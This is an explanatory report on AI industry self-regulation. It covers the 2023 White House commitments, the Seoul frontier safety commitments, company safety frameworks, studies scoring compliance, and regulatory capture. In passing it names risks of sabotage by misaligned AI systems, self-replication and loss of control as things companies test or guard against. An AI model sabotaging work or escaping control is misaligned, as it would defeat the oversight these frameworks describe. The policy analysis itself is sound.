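# Industry-Led AI Safety Initiatives and Public Oversight

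## Self-regulation, public oversight and regulatory capture

The companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, also write many of the safety rules for them. Since 2023 they have made safety pledges to governments. Many have published safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and how it will respond if a model has them. Several fund the Frontier Model Forum, an industry consortium, to share information and set common practice, and some let government staff test models before release. Governments have variously relied on these efforts, written parts of them into law, or accepted them in place of law.

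Self-regulation means that an industry writes rules and applies them to itself, but the term is broad. Ogus's encyclopedia entry *Self-Regulation* (1997) uses it for arrangements ranging from private ones with no legal rules behind them to systems in which the state delegates rule-writing and then enforces the rules. When the state sets the duty and industry helps write or apply the detailed rules, the arrangement is usually called co-regulation.

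Purely voluntary schemes, at one end of that range, cover only the companies willing to take part. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examines twenty technical controls on AI models in use, such as identity checks on customers, output filters and off-switches, and assesses which of them different authorities could use. It rates seven as central tools for a national regulator but only one for self-regulation, the practice of letting outsiders read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Self-regulation cannot use three of the controls because they need an independent party to verify a company's claims, and companies that set and apply their own standards cannot supply one. This last result depends partly on Ansari's definition of self-regulation, which excludes an industry that pays for accredited outside auditors. Such an industry might score better.

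### Why governments lean on the companies

A government that wants to know whether a new model could help someone build a biological weapon has few sources of information besides the company that trained it. Developers know what data they used, what safety problems arose during development and how the model did on internal tests, but much of this stays inside the company, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by an international group of experts. Repeating this work independently is unrealistic because a state-of-the-art model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Leading companies also run internal systems more capable than any they offer the public, so outside researchers who study the public models are not studying the most capable ones.

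Access to the model alone would not fix this. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026), which deals with lawsuits, counts seven sources of asymmetry between AI companies and the people who want information from them. These include the model, the data, expertise, and the tools that companies have for their own analyses. Someone without expertise does not know which documents to ask for and cannot tell when a technical answer is wrong. A regulator with a small technical staff is in much the same position as such a plaintiff.

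*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) extends this point with a distinction from the sociology of science between knowing enough to talk credibly with developers and being able to build the systems. Officials can acquire the first kind of expertise without the second. The paper argues that AI governance relies on this conversational expertise, which begins to fall short as models become more capable. Forcing companies to disclose more then helps less than hoped, because officials' limited expertise is an obstacle as well as secrecy.

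Many AI laws cover only developers above some threshold, often set by the amount of computation used to train a model. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes a circular problem that arises when a company uses a system only internally. The regulator can demand information only from developers the law covers, but whether the law covers a developer depends on facts only that developer knows.

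A company can also revise its own policy much faster than a parliament can amend a statute. This is an attraction of self-regulation, because major legislation takes years to draft and negotiate while the best models improve noticeably from month to month. But later revisions of company policies suggest that it is a problem too.

AI companies have a conflict of interest when they assess the risks of their own models. A developer that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival, and many of the harms from a model fall on people who neither made it nor bought it. Developers therefore have reasons to underestimate the risks, even though they have the best information about them.

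### Five connections to public authority

An industry effort can connect to public authority in five main ways:

- A pledge to a government. In July 2023 seven AI companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House.
- Testing by agreement. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US body now named the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) access to new models before release.
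- A code that serves as proof of compliance with a law. Developers that sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice can use it to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act.
- A statute that makes a company's own policy binding. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and to follow it.
- A private regulator under public supervision. Dean Ball, in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), proposed that private bodies certify the developers that opt in, with authorisation and oversight from government.

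The pledge is the loosest of these. A voluntary commitment carries no legal penalty of its own. Ansari classes the White House pledges as self-regulation, where enforcement rests on reputation, contract and pressure between the parties rather than on government action. A company can revise its promise alone, and no body can compel it to perform. Testing by agreement gives officials an actual look at the model, though a developer that dislikes the terms can decline to sign. (The UK AI Security Institute, or UK AISI, does the same kind of testing as CAISI.)

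The European code and the Californian statute both have legal backing, but signatories of the code follow a common text, while under SB 53 each company writes its own framework. Legal scholars were already discussing a stricter form of the SB 53 approach, "enforced self-regulation", in the early 1980s. A public agency would check each company's rules against government guidelines and ratify them, after which a violation would be an offence. The company's head of compliance would have a statutory duty to report to the agency if management ignored a violation. SB 53 has no ratification step, so much depends on what a company chooses to put in its framework.

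Voluntary commitments can also shape binding rules. Twelve companies had published safety frameworks by December 2025, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) traces their influence on binding rules in the EU, California and New York. Some advocates hoped for this. Holden Karnofsky, who gave the "if-then" commitment its general form (if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place), argued that voluntary adoption could produce prototypes for later regulation. A pledge can therefore matter even if nobody can enforce it today. But a company that writes its framework early also partly drafts the law that will later bind it, which is the source of much of the worry about regulatory capture.

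### Four questions about accountability

Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), an article about European governance, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which is narrower than the common use of the word for almost anything good about an institution. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum might be a court, a parliament or a journalist. Applying this definition to an AI company's safety effort means answering four questions.

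Bovens's forum needs a specific duty to judge a company's conduct against. A promise to take safety seriously is too vague, because almost any conduct is consistent with it. If a company promises to test every new model for help with biological weapons before release, it breaks that promise by releasing a model untested.

Publishing a safety framework helps outsiders see whether the company follows it, but for Bovens transparency alone is not accountability, because published information may not reach anyone whose job is to examine it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found few outside assessments of whether developers follow their frameworks, partly because the frameworks are recent, public information is scarce, and no standard external audit existed. An external auditor who checks that a company's safety controls exist and work would fill part of this gap.

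Under a voluntary framework, the developer usually decides whether its own model has crossed a danger threshold and what that implies. The developer can also change the commitment. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, citing the problem of acting alone while others carry on.

Bovens considered the possibility of sanctions essential to accountability, whether or not anyone ever imposes them. Without that possibility, the actor is only handing over information. He allowed for soft consequences, such as bad publicity or a ruined career, so a voluntary commitment is not necessarily empty. A company that publicly breaks one may lose customers or staff. But soft consequences, like large fines, depend on someone noticing the breach, which in turn depends on who can see what the company is doing.

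### What counts as regulatory capture

Regulatory capture and accountability are separate issues. A company may be unaccountable without having shaped any public rule in its favour, and a strict law with real penalties may still favour the firms that lobbied for it. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell et al., 2024) defines capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. Under this definition, a bad law that companies did not influence is a policy failure but not capture, and a law that companies lobbied for is not capture if it serves the public interest.

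Public argument about AI mostly uses a narrower and older idea of capture from Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), although he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" there, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*. Stigler argued that an industry, as a rule, acquires its regulation, which then works mainly for the industry's benefit. Established firms want the state's power to coerce more than its money, because a cash subsidy attracts newcomers until everyone's share shrinks, whereas a rule that keeps newcomers out protects existing firms' profits.

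His cases came from transport and banking. The US Civil Aeronautics Board had not let any new trunk airline start since it was created in 1938. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railway. The AI counterpart would be to require a licence for training frontier models and set conditions that only the present leaders could afford to meet.

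Firms can also press for weaker rules or none, and Moss and Carpenter call their success in doing so corrosive capture in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* (2014). They think this kind of pressure is probably now far more common than pressure for entry barriers, partly because agencies that supervise a single industry have become rarer, and the newer health, safety and environmental rules mostly cost firms money. In AI, corrosive capture could mean an exemption for a favoured type of developer, or a pledge that prevents a statute from being passed. It could also happen through preemption, if Congress used federal law to displace state rules and put nothing adequate in their place. Most of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed in early 2024 feared weak or absent rules, though most did not think that US policy was already captured.

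A single rule can be too weak to constrain the leading companies and still be a barrier for others. One interviewee, a former congressional staffer, suggested that large companies may want the law to codify what they already do, since this spares them new spending and forces competitors to meet the same standard. Statutes that build on company frameworks raise this suspicion, and the only way to confirm or dispel it is to examine which companies bear which duties.

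Even people who distrust regulators disagree about how much to worry about the kind of capture Stigler described, in which firms use regulation to keep out competitors. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, expects technology-specific law to entrench incumbents, because the gains from a skewed rule go to a few large firms that can organise, while the costs are spread thinly over everyone else. Ball, who is also wary of a central AI regulator, writes that technology companies have very rarely lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades. The incentives Dickinson describes would also lead large firms to seek weak rules, so they do not by themselves show which kind of capture to expect.

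### Why influence alone is not capture

AI firms hold the information regulators need, so any workable AI rule will reflect industry advice. Reiss (2014) would stop using the word "capture" for close relations between regulators and firms altogether, because the label condemns the relationship before anyone has looked at its benefits. That seems to go too far, since some of these relationships do become harmful. But capture is hard to identify from outside, because honest regulation can look much like it. Moss and Carpenter describe work by Nolan McCarty on complex industries, where a regulator can honestly pursue the public interest and still make decisions that seem to favour the firms, because it needs their knowledge. The public may even do better under those decisions than under a ban or no regulation.

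Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a demanding standard for claims of capture. Someone who alleges capture should say in refutable terms what the public interest required, and show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry's interests. Evidence that the industry benefited is not sufficient, so they should also show that it acted intentionally, and effectively enough to account plausibly for an appreciable part of the shift.

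Much of the best-known evidence for regulatory capture shows what people in industry wanted or expected rather than what regulators did. In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railroad regulator. The Commission, he wrote, "satisfies the popular clamor for a government supervision of railroads" while the supervision was almost entirely nominal. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it records only one interested observer's prediction, not the Commission's later conduct. An AI executive's private preference for voluntary pledges would likewise be evidence of motive but not of outcome.

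The public interest is the hardest of these elements to define for AI. Wei and colleagues identified fourteen different goals for regulation in their seventeen interviews, from preventing harm to innovation and legal certainty. Two people can agree on who lobbied for what and still disagree about whether the result is capture, because only one of them wanted the stricter law.

Capture also varies in degree. Moss and Carpenter call it strong when a regulation's benefits, minus its costs and the losses from capture, fall below the minimum net benefit that makes a policy worth having. Above that threshold capture is weak, which means the rule is worse than it should be but repealing it would leave the public worse off still. This test suits a law that companies have visibly shaped and that could be repealed. It is less useful for a law that never passed, because the outcome would have to be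 compared with the rule that would have existed without the lobbying, which nobody can observe.

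## The 2023 White House commitments and how well companies kept them

On 21 July 2023 President Biden brought seven companies to the White House to announce eight voluntary commitments on AI safety. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) names them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In September the White House announced eight more signatories: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024.

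The White House and the companies both treated the pledge as temporary. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), which contains the full July text, called the commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations. The companies said they intended to keep them until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. In *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, the center's Paul Scharre also thought the pledge a valuable first step that had to lead to binding rules.

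### The eight promises and their scope

The companies promised to:

1. Have their own staff and outside experts red-team new models, which means trying to make them do harmful things. The tests should cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, tool use, self-replication and societal risks such as bias.
2. Work toward sharing information with other companies and governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards.
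3. Protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, from hackers and disloyal staff. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model.
4. Reward outsiders who find and report flaws, for example through a bug bounty.
5. Develop watermarks or other ways for people to recognise AI-generated audio and images.
6. Publish a report on each significant new model, covering its capabilities, limitations, appropriate and inappropriate uses, and safety tests.
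7. Prioritise research on societal risks, including bias and threats to privacy.
8. Build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change, and support public education about AI.

Some of the commitments are much easier to break than others. A company breaks the sixth if it doesn't publish a report, but the second only requires it to "work toward" sharing information, and the seventh commits it "generally" to aims such as protecting children. None of the eight sets a deadline or a minimum amount of testing. Some call for outside oversight, but Fortune (2023) noted on the day of the announcement that they did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

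Where a commitment in the July text mentioned particular models, it covered only those more powerful overall than the current industry frontier, which then meant models such as GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2. Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* described this explicit focus on frontier models as notable. This limit suited the seven original signatories better than the companies that joined in September. Cohere, for instance, could have released its best model yet without testing it or reporting on it, as long as another company already had a better one.

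The September text, in the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), closed that gap by covering any model more powerful than the signing company's most advanced one. But it compared new models with the best the company had "produced", while the July text referred to released models. A developer with a stronger system in internal use could argue that a weaker public release was out of scope. The September text was also softer in places. Companies would red-team and share information in ways consistent with privacy law and their contracts, and would attend to the listed risks "where relevant" to the model.

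### Turning the promises into scores

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) was the first comprehensive study of whether the signatories kept their promises. It divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, two to seven per commitment, each based on an excerpt from the text. It rated 16 companies on every indicator, for a total of 480 scores. A company earned a point if its own public documents, up to 31 December 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Press reports and leaks did not count. Two members of the research team scored every indicator independently, and the whole team settled disagreements.

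The companies earned 256 of 480 possible points, a mean of 53%, though different versions of the paper give means from 52% to 54%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 points (83%), and Apple scored lowest, with four (13%). Apple earned its points for joining a government-run AI safety consortium, reporting what its models could do, and publishing research on safety and on privacy.

All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which they had good commercial reasons to do anyway. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, through their testing agreements with CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI.

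Scores were lowest on the security of model weights, where the 16 companies together earned 8 of 48 possible points, or 17%. Each company could earn one point for each of three indicators: cybersecurity practices for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and access only for staff who need it. OpenAI and Microsoft earned two points each, for secure research environments and access controls. Anthropic also earned two, for its cybersecurity practices and its insider-risk programme. Amazon earned one for cybersecurity and Google one for access controls. The other 11 companies earned none.

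In the detailed tables, Wang and colleagues gave Palantir all three points by default because, as far as they knew, it did not develop frontier models. This raises the total to 11 out of 48, or 23%, and the conference paper includes both this percentage and the earlier one. Leaving Palantir out gives 8 out of 45, or 18%, so the result is poor by any of these counts.

Default points have a larger effect on the score for watermarking, the highest-scoring commitment at 92%. Companies whose main models produce no audio or images received all four points automatically. The other companies averaged 84%, still higher than the average for any other commitment. But default points substantially inflate some companies' totals. Half of Palantir's 14 points in the detailed tables are for practices that did not apply to it.

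### Limits of the study

A company that kept a promise without publishing any evidence scored zero. This rule is harsh because the signatories mostly did not promise to publish evidence, though they did agree to publish model reports and disclose red-teaming procedures in them. It is harshest for weight security, where a company may keep quiet to avoid helping attackers. The 17% figure therefore shows how little the public can confirm, and a company that scored zero may still have good security.

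Wang and colleagues accept that complete openness about security could be harmful. But they argue that companies could probably disclose more without harm, since at least one company publicly met each of the three indicators. This seems right for basic facts, such as whether an insider-threat programme exists. The case for secrecy is even weaker for the bug bounties and similar rewards in the fourth commitment, because bounties need publicity to attract many reports. Companies earned only 34% of the points on that commitment, and eight earned none.

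Yes-or-no scores also don't distinguish token efforts from serious ones. *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, a Transformer article written a year after the July pledge, cites Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who had assessed AI companies' safety work. He thought most companies were technically meeting most commitments, but often weakly. For instance, the bounty programmes of Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. Google and Meta still had bounties that covered AI in some form, and the pledge's wording required little more.

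The scoring was strict in other cases. OpenAI and Microsoft set up a $2 million fund for AI education among voters and vulnerable communities, but OpenAI got no point for helping citizens understand AI. The scorers judged that the fund's description covered the technology's capabilities but not its nature, limitations or impact.

Many of the scores were also hard to decide. The two scorers initially agreed on 363 of the 480, or 76%, which Wang and colleagues describe as substantial agreement. That is a little generous, because two people awarding points at random, at about the final rate of 53%, would agree half the time. Google lost the point for red-teaming all the listed risks because its published tests did not cover tool use, yet the note explaining why Anthropic received the point does not mention tool use either. The scorers initially disagreed on about seven indicators per company,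 so OpenAI's one-point lead over Anthropic means very little. The gap between the top and bottom companies is too large to be explained by such disagreements.

A more serious limit is that the study cannot show whether the pledge changed anything, because a company could have scored well by carrying on as before. The law firm Slaughter and May observed that companies would already be red-teaming their models before release. The study's automated searches covered what each company had done since the beginning of 2023, so steps taken months before the first signing could earn points. The study also did not compare signatories with developers that had not signed.

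### Why members of the Frontier Model Forum scored highest

The six highest-scoring companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum at the end of 2024. OpenAI scored 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, and Amazon and Meta 67% each. IBM scored highest outside the Forum, with 53%. The members averaged 74% and the other ten companies 41%, according to Wang and colleagues.

Part of this gap comes from the scoring. Membership alone earned companies the points for two of the 30 indicators: sharing information with other companies and belonging to a body that shares information about risks. Without these two indicators, the gap shrinks only from about 34 percentage points to about 30.

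The Forum may have helped its members comply, and it has published technical reports intended partly for that purpose. Amazon and Meta, the lowest-scoring members, joined only in May 2024, seven months before the cut-off for evidence, which left little time for membership to change how they worked. Two companies are too few to prove much, though.

It seems more likely that the same companies would have done well on both counts anyway. The White House wrote the July text with frontier developers in mind, and a firm that trains frontier models has more reason to test them for weapons risks and join a frontier consortium than one that mainly sells business software. Wang and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why the July signatories scored higher, averaging 69% against 45% for the September group. They suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better.

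Early signing and Forum membership overlap too closely in the data to separate their effects, because the July group consisted of the six members plus Inflection. Inflection scored 37%, so signing early did not guarantee a good result. Being a large company did not guarantee one either, since Apple came last, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

### Three recommendations for future pledges

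Wang and colleagues trace much of the trouble to the design of the commitments, and make three recommendations to governments that seek such pledges:

- Make each commitment precise, with a specific goal and a statement of what evidence would show that the company has met it.
- Target commitments at particular companies or at particular layers of the AI supply chain. A company that trains no models has few weights to protect.
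- Make it possible for the public to verify what companies did, for example by having each one report six months after signing on the actions it took for each commitment.

The second recommendation had a precedent. In 2024 the White House secured a separate set of voluntary commitments against image-based sexual abuse, which gave Meta and Microsoft different duties because they run different platforms.

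Voluntary pledges are harder to make precise because a company that dislikes an exact requirement can refuse to sign. Vague wording may have been necessary to get 16 companies to sign. Several people told Transformer that the commitments were still a good first step.

The six-month report would address the problem of companies saying nothing, and might show what a company had changed since signing, but it would not settle whether the company's account was accurate. Some signatories had already published their own assessments, and Wang and colleagues disagreed with several of them. Meta counted its public releases about its models as information sharing, although Wang and colleagues gave that point only for information beyond what was already public. Salesforce took credit for a bug bounty meant to prevent AI-powered attacks, but did not specify that the programme covered its own AI systems.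 Someone outside the company would have to check such claims, and would probably have to do so in confidence when they concerned the security of model weights.

### After the executive order

In October 2023 President Biden signed the executive order on AI that he had promised alongside the pledge. The White House later described it as building on the companies' commitments. Unlike those commitments, the order was mandatory, and it required developers of the most powerful models to report safety test results to the government. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

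The revocation did not cancel the commitments, which were the companies' own promises. Under their terms, they were to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues, and revoking the order made federal regulation seem more distant. The text leaves open who decides when a law covers enough of those issues to replace the commitments. A company bound by the EU's AI Act or a state law could argue that the law had already replaced them.

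The bigger change was in who might press the companies to comply. The pledge named no body to monitor them. In July 2023 the White House had said only that the Biden administration would "continue to remind these companies of their responsibilities", and that administration had since left office. Its successor had different priorities. In early 2025 Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that "pro-growth AI policies" should come before safety (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*), and in September 2026 the new administration made its own accord with AI companies.

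Around the start of March 2025, Anthropic removed the 2023 commitments from the transparency section of its website. OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website* reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, noticed the change. People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) reports that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark then said the company still intended to honour them. Removing the commitments from the website did not in itself break them, but the pledge had no procedure for withdrawing, so outsiders had to rely on a watchdog and an executive's statement to learn whether it still applied.

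Later that month Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most capable model, without a safety report. The omission is a better test of compliance than most of the 480 scores, because the sixth commitment was fairly specific and anyone could see that the report was missing. Nolan and Kahn thought the pledge almost certainly covered the model. They also found that OpenAI had published its safety report on Deep Research weeks after releasing the system.

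Google published a first document about three weeks after the model came out, and promised a fuller technical report once the final version was generally available. It told Fortune that any suggestion it had gone back on its commitments was "inaccurate". Google had some basis for saying this, because it had labelled the release a "preview" and the commitment required reports on public releases but set no deadline for them. But people were already using the model, and a safety report is most useful before they start. A deadline in the text, the kind of precision that Wang and colleagues recommend, would have made it clear whether Google had broken the commitment.

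The press criticized Google for its lateness, and in August British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of a "breach of trust", as Fortune (2025) reported. The company replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments. Under the White House pledge, no official was responsible for deciding who was right.

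## The Seoul commitments and the companies' own safety frameworks

Ten months after the White House pledge, the British and South Korean governments secured a second one that was easier to check. At the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Besides the main American developers, the signatories included Mistral in France, Zhipu in China, Naver and Samsung in South Korea, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates. Magic, Nvidia and the Chinese developers 01.AI and MiniMax joined later, bringing the total to 20.

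The commitments concern severe risks. Under the text, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces in an archive of AI policy documents, a company has to:

- Assess a frontier model's risks before releasing it and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
- Set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it, and explain how it chose them.
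- Describe how it will find and apply safeguards that keep risks below the thresholds.
- Set out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. In the extreme case, it promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".
- Be publicly transparent about how it does all this, except where openness would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit.

Each company chooses its own thresholds, so it decides how strict its promise not to deploy is. It may also change its approach as the science develops, as long as it announces and explains the change. The text doesn't specify who judges compliance or any penalty. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed the pledge in the UK government's press release announcing it, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), but added that other regulatory measures would have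 to accompany it.

### Who published a framework

By December 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published the safety framework they had promised, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Six had not: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* counts eight signatories that broke the promise, which matches METR's list if IBM and Samsung are among them.

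The deadline seems to have prompted some companies to adopt frameworks. An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that over half of the known frameworks dated from 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI had adopted theirs in 2023, so they had less to do to meet the pledge. Companies that missed the deadline suffered no obvious consequence. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy nonprofit, reported in its *AI Safety Index* (2026) that Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no framework.

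### From threshold to release at Anthropic

Anthropic's framework is a good one to follow in detail because the company has revised it more openly than most. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July has thresholds for help with known chemical and biological weapons, help with novel ones, sabotage by misaligned AI systems, and the automation of research. A model crosses the lower weapons threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain a potentially catastrophic weapon and use it.

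Anthropic's policy does not list the tests that determine whether a model has crossed a threshold, because the company thinks it cannot yet specify them in detail. Instead, its experts run evaluations, outside parties run some "as appropriate", and the experts weigh the results alongside other evidence.

For the lower weapons threshold, Anthropic promises safeguards at least as strong as its current ones. These include classifiers (programs that screen for dangerous requests and answers), red-teaming, bug bounties and security controls. Anthropic expects them to stop individuals and small teams from becoming much more dangerous, but does not guarantee this because attackers adapt.

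The experts then draft a Risk Report. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, covering all its public models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than those covered in earlier reports. The report must describe the risk that remains after safeguards and explain why the benefits justify it. Colleagues look for weaknesses in the draft.

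The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and what development or release may follow. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board. If a major part of the case for going ahead is that rivals' models make the risk largely unavoidable, the board and the trust must both approve the report as well.

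Anthropic can release a new model without waiting for its next Risk Report or getting outside approval. If it judges the model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public, it publishes a separate analysis at release.

Anthropic must get external review of a Risk Report if the trust requests it, or if the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version omits so much that readers could not judge the conclusions. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they can publish anything except confidential details. But they may receive the report up to a week after the board does and then have 30 days to comment, so their criticism can arrive after the decision.

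Much therefore depends on how Anthropic defines the automated-research threshold. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also crossed if AI progress doubles in pace, with two years of progress happening in one, and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. If computing power and algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, the combined yearly gain is ninefold, and doubling the pace would raise it to about 81-fold.

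In July 2026 Anthropic said that the "doubled pace" threshold is not met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be far slower without AI tools. It reasons that such a trend might continue instead of speeding up. That is a fair reading of a threshold meant to catch runaway progress, but it also means that AI could do a great deal of the company's research without triggering a compulsory outside review.

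### Scores for the frameworks

The most detailed assessment comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each framework received 0 to 100% on each criterion, with "we may" scoring lower than "we will". The median overall score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, for the version of its framework before the 2026 rewrite, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Cohere scored lowest with 8%.

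Scores this low partly reflect the benchmark, which Stelling and colleagues call aspirational. But a framework that combined the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54%, so companies could do much better by copying each other. Ten of the 12 scored at least 50% for explaining how they decide whether to go ahead with a model. They did much worse on safeguards against losing control of an AI system, where the median was 6%. None promised to let outside evaluators write up their findings without interference. (G42's third place, with 24%, deserves some caution, because SaferAI helped to write its framework.)

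The Future of Life Institute asked seven experts to grade nine companies on 37 indicators, four of which concerned frameworks. Five of the nine had published one:

| Company | Stelling and colleagues, 2025 | Future of Life Institute's framework grade, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
| xAI | 16% | D |

The two rankings are similar but not fully independent evidence, because the institute's four framework indicators have the same headings as SaferAI's four groups of criteria. The institute has also long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several of the graders share its concerns. Mistral, which came last overall, told Axios that the index penalises open models, whose users can add the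 safety controls they need. That may excuse some of its low marks, but it does not explain why Mistral failed to publish the framework it had promised.

Neither assessment could establish whether companies do what their frameworks require. Stelling and colleagues scored only the written frameworks. The Future of Life Institute also looked at published test results and company surveys, but had to assume that the companies' reports were truthful. The evidence on compliance comes mainly from individual cases.

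### Disputes over compliance

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a safety report, which raised questions about whether it had kept its Seoul commitments as well as its White House pledge. In Seoul, Google had promised to be transparent about how it assessed its models, but the commitments did not require a report for each model or set a deadline for publishing one. They also allowed Google to withhold commercially sensitive details from the public.

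It was then supposed to share those details with "trusted actors", including its home government where appropriate. The text defines the home government by where a company has its headquarters. For Google that means the United States, although Google DeepMind is based in London. The British lawmakers who protested in August therefore had no clear right to the test results, even though their government had helped to broker the pledge.

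Their complaint still had merit, because Google had promised to assess risks before release, and without a report the public could not tell whether it had done so properly. Google DeepMind's own framework would not have resolved this, since the version that Stelling and colleagues scored later in 2025 contained no commitment to publish evaluation results.

xAI's release of Grok 4 in July 2025 was a clearer breach. xAI had committed in its framework to share evaluation results, but released the model without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. Its draft framework had also included specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded them in tests of hacking ability. The final framework, published in August, no longer contained those thresholds. xAI may have had a good reason to drop them, but removing a limit just after a model has passed it makes the limit look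 worthless.

In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days late and had left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged the effect on safety minimal. It then lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that the shorter one led to rushed work. Anthropic disclosed more than most companies have, but it also decided for itself to extend the deadline it had missed.

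### How companies loosened their frameworks

Google DeepMind and xAI changed their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were scoring them. Google DeepMind had defined one danger threshold as AI that substantially accelerates AI research, for example by doubling its 2020–2024 pace. The next version removed the figure and the dates. It also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function", and allowed the company to compare a model's added risk with that of competitors' models when deciding on a release. xAI changed "would" to "may" in several places and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards.

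Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes. The Seoul commitments allow companies to revise their approach but require them to explain why publicly, so both companies appear to have broken that part of the pledge. The changes may not have affected what either company did internally, but without an explanation, outsiders cannot tell whether a company made them because it had learned something or because it wanted more freedom to act.

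In 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to say that the company may adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum has defended this kind of flexibility in general terms, arguing that fixed thresholds could disadvantage careful developers if competitors go ahead with weaker protections. Stelling and colleagues warn that when companies measure themselves against each other, one that lowers its standards also lowers the baseline for the rest.

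Anthropic made the largest change. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures in place to keep the risk acceptable. The policy already allowed that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a competitor lacked equivalent ones, on the grounds that this would add little to the total risk. The February 2026 rewrite went much further by separating what Anthropic will do regardless of others from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it no longer commits to follow alone.

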